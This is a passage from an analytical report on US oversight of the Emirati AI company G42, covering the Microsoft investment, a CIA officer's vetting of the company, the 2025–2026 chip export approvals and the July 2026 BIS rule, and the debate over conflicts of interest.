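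Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft told Reuters that arbitration would let it avoid the Emirati courts and seize assets in many countries. This partly makes up for the lack of independent oversight of G42 in Abu Dhabi.

But the agreement relies on Microsoft to police a company it partly owns, supplies and sells alongside. Microsoft has since said it will invest $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, so falling out with G42 would be expensive. It also has a reason to be strict, because it needs US export licences and could lose them if American technology leaked. A month before the deal, a US review board had sharply criticised Microsoft's own security over a hack in which Chinese attackers obtained senior officials' data.

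The ban on surveillance is especially hard to assess without the text, because the contract's definition of surveillance determines whether the ban affects Presight's police business.

Raimondo said that the agreement did not authorise the transfer of AI models or of the processors needed to develop them. A second phase might include the export of chips and model weights (the parameters of a trained model). Smith told Reuters that nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was using them, and that a promising technical solution was at least a year away. Meanwhile, Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of a data centre with restricted access.

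### The CIA officer

American officials also checked for themselves. After another trip to Abu Dhabi, Estevez concluded that G42 was keeping its commitments, but others in the administration were less sure, and the White House turned to the CIA. The Wall Street Journal's *The CIA Operative Who Spied on the U.A.E* made the story public in July 2026. It is about Jonny Gannon, a veteran officer chosen by William Burns, the agency's director. Burns introduced him to Tahnoon as one of the Americans working to free hostages held by Hamas. Gannon was in fact the CIA's station chief, working under cover at the US embassy.

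Gannon examined G42's leadership, technology partnerships and security practices, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Journal's report. Xiao told him that Americans could visit G42's data centres and question its employees. But over more than six months, Gannon also became the channel through which Emirati officials learned what Washington wanted G42 to change. He quietly warned Xiao or the Emirati authorities when US intelligence contradicted Xiao's promises.

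This was an efficient way to get G42 to change, but it made the results harder to trust. A company that learns what an investigator has found can fix the problem or hide it better, and either way the problem would disappear from view. Gannon's access to Xiao and Tahnoon may have helped him tell the difference, but he was also, in effect, judging changes he had helped arrange.

Gannon's role in Washington is a further complication. According to Nasha Niva, officials on the National Security Council who favoured working with the UAE tended to distrust the CIA's analysts. They called Gannon for his personal opinion and told him what to say to Tahnoon. In June 2024 he flew to Washington with Tahnoon on the Emirati royal family's Boeing 787. At Tahnoon's estate in Virginia, Xiao warned officials that the Chinese company DeepSeek could soon threaten America's lead in AI, and the Americans argued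 about whether he was right.

Gannon retired in summer 2025, according to his Middle East Institute biography. NDTV reports that he now helps connect American companies with Emirati officials. There is no sign that he expected this work when he was assessing G42, but a sceptic would have preferred a final judgement from someone who did not later do business in the country. Washington demanded an independent audit in 2023, but the published summaries of the Journal's report do not include an auditor's name or any findings.

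### The White House and the committee chairmen

On 24 June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, the White House technology adviser, defended the Microsoft deal at the Council on Foreign Relations. He called the effort to use Microsoft "as an alternative to Huawei" a positive development, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment in UAE AI* (Lim, 2024). Chhabra argued that the United States wants trusted digital infrastructure wherever it has a large military or economic presence, so it benefits when a partner stops using Huawei.

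Two Republican chairmen, Michael McCaul of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and John Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher at the Select Committee, were more worried about where American technology would go next. In a letter to Jake Sullivan on 10 July, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), they asked for an official National Intelligence Council assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party, the military and the rest of the Chinese state. They wanted it to cover the risk that research and engineering knowledge, as well as hardware, would reach China. They asked to see the results before any technology, services or research went to G42, and to be briefed before the second phase began.

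McCaul and Moolenaar pointed out that the UAE's president had recently discussed cooperation on AI in Beijing. They also said that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some working to evade American sanctions, but they did not name the entities. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party acknowledged in its release on the letter that G42 had announced a break with "some problematic Chinese entities".

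Chhabra and the chairmen could both be right. Removing Huawei's machines makes it harder for Huawei to spy on a network or reach the equipment beside its own, but it doesn't stop G42 from selling computing time to a Chinese customer or sharing what it learns from an American partner. To prevent that, the United States needed controls on G42's customers and staff, and the chairmen wanted an intelligence assessment before relying on those controls.

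It is not publicly known whether the National Intelligence Council ever wrote the assessment, which would probably have been classified. The administration approved the export of advanced chips to a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE in September, about two months after the letter, according to one source cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The licence required Microsoft to keep out anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China. It also prohibited anyone from China or another country under a US arms embargo from using the facility to train models. Because Microsoft operated the site, the administration could argue that it had not transferred the chips to G42.

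In February 2026 the American government made a firmer claim about G42. Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, told a congressional hearing that to the best of his knowledge G42 had severed its Chinese ties, and that he was relying on thorough due diligence, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Helberg was speaking on the record, but he was also defending chip sales his administration had already approved.

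That month G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" a stronger system for securing American chips, as The National (2026) reported. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot that uses cryptography to track the work done on G42's AI clusters and lets American partners see in real time who is using them. If the pilot works as described, it would help detect Chinese customers renting restricted chips from abroad, which a physical inspection could easily miss. It would not reveal whether G42 had shared its own software or expertise with a Chinese company, as the missile report alleged.

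## Why did the United States agree to supply G42 with advanced chips?

The Biden administration's September 2024 licence kept the chips under Microsoft's control. Within two years the Trump administration was letting G42 buy its own, first under licence and then without one. Officials said they wanted Gulf data centres to run on American technology and Emirati money to help build data centres in the United States. By 2026 they also said they wanted to recognise the UAE's support in the war with Iran.

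### The May 2025 framework

President Biden's last chip policy, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have capped how many advanced chips the UAE could buy. The Commerce Department rescinded it on 13 May 2025, just before President Trump visited the Gulf. But chip sales to the UAE still needed government approval under older rules, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains.

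Two days later, Trump and the Emirati president attended the unveiling of a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Commerce Department described a one-gigawatt data centre within a planned five-gigawatt campus, the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42 would lead the work with American partners under a new framework between the two governments. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for advanced chips.

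The preliminary agreement reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Middle East Eye reported that 400,000 would go to projects run by American firms and 100,000 directly to G42. The Senate Banking Democrats describe a five-year plan, which would give G42 500,000 chips in all. Before the announcement, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) put G42's possible purchases at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, an older Nvidia model. The two estimates for G42 match if each new chip is equivalent to two or three H100s.

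### Stargate UAE

The first phase of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI. Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners, according to G42's announcement, published by AAP as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. Construction of the $30 billion cluster began in 2025. G42 planned to have the first 200 megawatts running in 2026, a date that EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave in late October of that year.

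The war with Iran is likely to change the plans for the rest of the campus. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The Straits Times reported that by September the Emirati authorities were likely to spread the later phases across the country and were considering putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. The first phase would continue, with some protection against air attack. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review".

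### The approvals of 2025

In October 2025 the Commerce Department approved billions of dollars' worth of chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, and G42 reportedly got none. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, a G42 spokesperson responded that the company had "gold-standard" protections and could safely own the chips itself. The Wall Street Journal had reported that some US officials wanted to deny G42 direct access altogether.

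On 19 November, the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which are Nvidia Blackwell chips. It gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance. This was about a third of the 100,000 chips G42 had hoped to receive each year. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, half the size of Stargate UAE's first stage. Xiao said in January that the first deliveries would bring the full 200 megawatts online. He may have been including chips that American partners could import under their own licences.

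The department required G42 to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS would monitor its compliance, but its statement did not list the requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish them. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether BIS could inspect G42's sites whenever it wanted or would mostly read G42's own reports.

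Some of the monitoring was still unfinished months later. In February 2026 Helberg told Congress that G42's planned monitoring system, the "common operating picture", could give American policymakers "total transparency", according to Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (2026). But in its account of a meeting with the UAE on 26 March, the State Department said G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also said that another G42 system, its Regulated Technology Environment for handling American technology, was "already operational".

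By early July only a "first batch" of chips, of unknown size, had reached G42, according to Just Security.

### The July 2026 rule

BIS then dropped the licence requirement for G42 in a rule called *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The rule took effect on 10 July 2026 and appeared four days later in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

BIS sorts countries into groups, which help determine when exporters can ship without a licence. The rule removed the UAE from two groups that face extra restrictions, D:3 (chemical and biological items) and D:4 (missile technology), and added it to A:5, a favoured group that includes NATO members and other allies. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the UAE is the only A:5 member outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate their restrictions. Israel and Saudi Arabia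 are not in A:5.

When BIS took the UAE out of country group D:4, it kept the licence requirement for advanced chips there but exempted a list of named recipients. The change could have ended the requirement for the UAE, because BIS had been enforcing it only for certain country groups, including D:4. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, corrected reports that the rule had removed licensing requirements altogether.

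An exporter can ship the chips without a licence only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list. Some of those listed also qualify for a wider exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers certain military items, commercial satellites and dual-use goods.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Wider exception? | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None given |
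| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None given |
| Companies not on the list | No | No | Not applicable |

Unlike G42, the eight American companies can use the wider exception to import, for example, thermal imaging cameras for guarding their data centres. The approval for government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies, so G42 could not rely on its links to the state if its own approval lapsed. BIS also kept its separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users, which apply even to approved entities.

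G42 and Core42 have less than nine months left to buy without a licence, because their approval lapses automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues a further notice. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that if the two fail to "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status. It did not define a US company. Even if G42 restructures in time, it would be wise to get a notice from BIS, because the expiry clause makes no automatic exception for companies that become American.

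If G42 applies, the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense Department no formal role, although some officials there had doubted that G42 would ever separate fully from China.

In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS cited as reasons the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for Operation Epic Fury (the US-Israeli campaign against Iran) and its commitment to preventing the diversion of American technology. BIS also said the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in the United States. Neither the announcement nor the rule discusses whether G42 had cut ties with China.

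The war probably explains the timing better than any new evidence about G42. The Wall Street Journal's report, which ran in Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026), presented the chips as a reward to the U.A.E. for backing the war. According to TNW, the Journal also reported that Tahnoon had approached the White House directly after the war began.

### Could G42 become an American company?

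According to Al Bayan, the Journal reported in July that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that Americans would own most of the company. On 3 September Al Bayan cited a Bloomberg report that G42 was holding exploratory talks with potential investors about raising billions of dollars.

Bloomberg then reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. According to TNW's summary, G42 had made no final decision, and a representative declined to comment.

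Selling a majority of G42 could take control away from Tahnoon, and Abu Dhabi may not want foreigners to control a group that runs its clinics and analyses data for its police. A new American company could instead own the chips and leave the rest of G42 as it is. That might satisfy BIS, since the rule leaves the term "U.S. company" open, but it would do less to reassure people who worry about Tahnoon's influence. In both cases the machines would still be in the UAE, within reach of its government, though US regulators and courts could more easily hold American owners to account.

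The deadline is a bigger risk to G42's own computing business than to Stargate UAE, because OpenAI and Oracle have approvals with no expiry date and could keep importing chips if G42's approval lapsed.

### The case for supplying the chips

Supporters of the chip sales want to limit China's influence in Abu Dhabi. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in *U.S. AI Statecraft* that the Gulf agreements tie the region's digital infrastructure to American technology instead of Chinese alternatives. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called the decision to sell to the UAE a turning point in making American technology the dominant standard, according to Combs's *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (2026).

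G42's removal of Huawei equipment is good evidence that access to American chips gave Washington leverage. But it is a stronger argument for selling chips with conditions than for the July rule. The CSIS researchers described a strategy of offering "swing states" access to American computing power "with strings attached", through conditions in export licences. By dropping the licence requirement for G42, BIS gave up its usual way of attaching those conditions to new shipments.

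Another argument, made by the Middle East Institute, is that the country with the most computing power will lead in AI, and that the United States should build abroad as well as at home to stay ahead of China. The Gulf has cheap energy and plenty of capital, and the UAE has promised matching investments that would help pay for data centres in the United States. The argument is stronger for sites that American companies run than for chips that G42 owns, because the United States can be more confident that the capacity at those sites will be available when it needs it.

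The UAE's help against Iran and its hosting of American forces are reasonable military grounds for favouring the country, but officials can learn little from them about whether a particular Emirati company will protect chips from China.

Supporters also argue that outsiders can audit the sites. A cluster of tens of thousands of chips is hard to move unnoticed, and its power use and computing jobs leave records. Combs's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, now chief executive of Core42, argued that the July rule would strengthen AI security. Auditing works only if independent auditors have the right to inspect and enough staff. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, but the agency's own chief considered enforcement understaffed, according to the headline of The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security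 Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026).

### The case against

Critics worry less about smuggling than about Chinese customers using the chips remotely. Just Security argues that the limits on remote access from China came from export licences that no longer apply. BIS requires all end users to be on its list, but it did not specify in the rule whether a customer who rents computing time without receiving a chip counts as an end user. Chips that G42 bought under the November licence may still carry its conditions. For new purchases, the United States relies more on G42 to screen its customers honestly.

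G42 has promised to do this and to let its American partners monitor it, but Helberg described the monitoring as voluntary. The Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 owns the framework and so could write standards that suit its interest in buying chips. Their report is partisan, but the objection is sound, given that US intelligence had reportedly contradicted some of Xiao's earlier assurances. The 2027 deadline gives G42 a strong reason to behave well until then. But BIS set no limit on how many chips G42 may buy before the deadline, and refusing to renew the approval would not recover those already bought.

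Just Security also argues that Washington gave up valuable leverage for very little. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relationship with China or Russia. BIS's announcement partly supports this, since it cited an investment promise from 2025 that the UAE had "reaffirmed". However, the promise to make G42 American would be a substantial concession if Abu Dhabi kept it.

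The UAE's location has also become a problem. Just Security's modelling found that a data centre there would probably earn less than one in the United States if construction were delayed by six months, construction costs other than computing equipment rose by 10 per cent, and yearly war insurance cost 0.5 per cent of the capital spent. Before the war, the UAE had an advantage in speed, because a 100-megawatt site took about 22 months to connect there, compared with two years in the United States.

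### World Liberty Financial

Some critics suspect that the Trump family's business interests influenced the decisions. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Tahnoon had secretly bought a large stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons had launched in 2024. Law in Action's *How AI Capital Flows to U.A.E* reproduces parts of the article, which called it unprecedented for a foreign official to take a major stake in an incoming president's company.

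The Senate Banking Democrats, drawing on the Journal, say that four days before Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front. They add that Xiao and Martin Edelman, both G42 directors, joined World Liberty's board, and that later in 2025 MGX used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

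Democrats raised the purchase at the February 2026 hearing, where Helberg rejected the suggestion of a trade. He said the suggestion wrongly assumed that the UAE could not otherwise have obtained the technology, when the United States wants to export AI chips. TNW noted that nobody had made a finding of improper conduct against any party.

The stake created a serious conflict of interest, but there is no public evidence that Tahnoon bought a policy decision with it. Some of the record suggests he did not. G42 got no chips in the October 2025 licences, nine months after the purchase, and Humain received the same allowance as G42 that November. The July rule is harder to judge because it favoured the UAE over Saudi Arabia. The UAE's part in the war could explain that, but it does not obviously explain why BIS said it intended to "favorably review" licence applications for chips and servers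 involving MGX. BIS gave no reason for singling out the firm. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the rule and called on the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).
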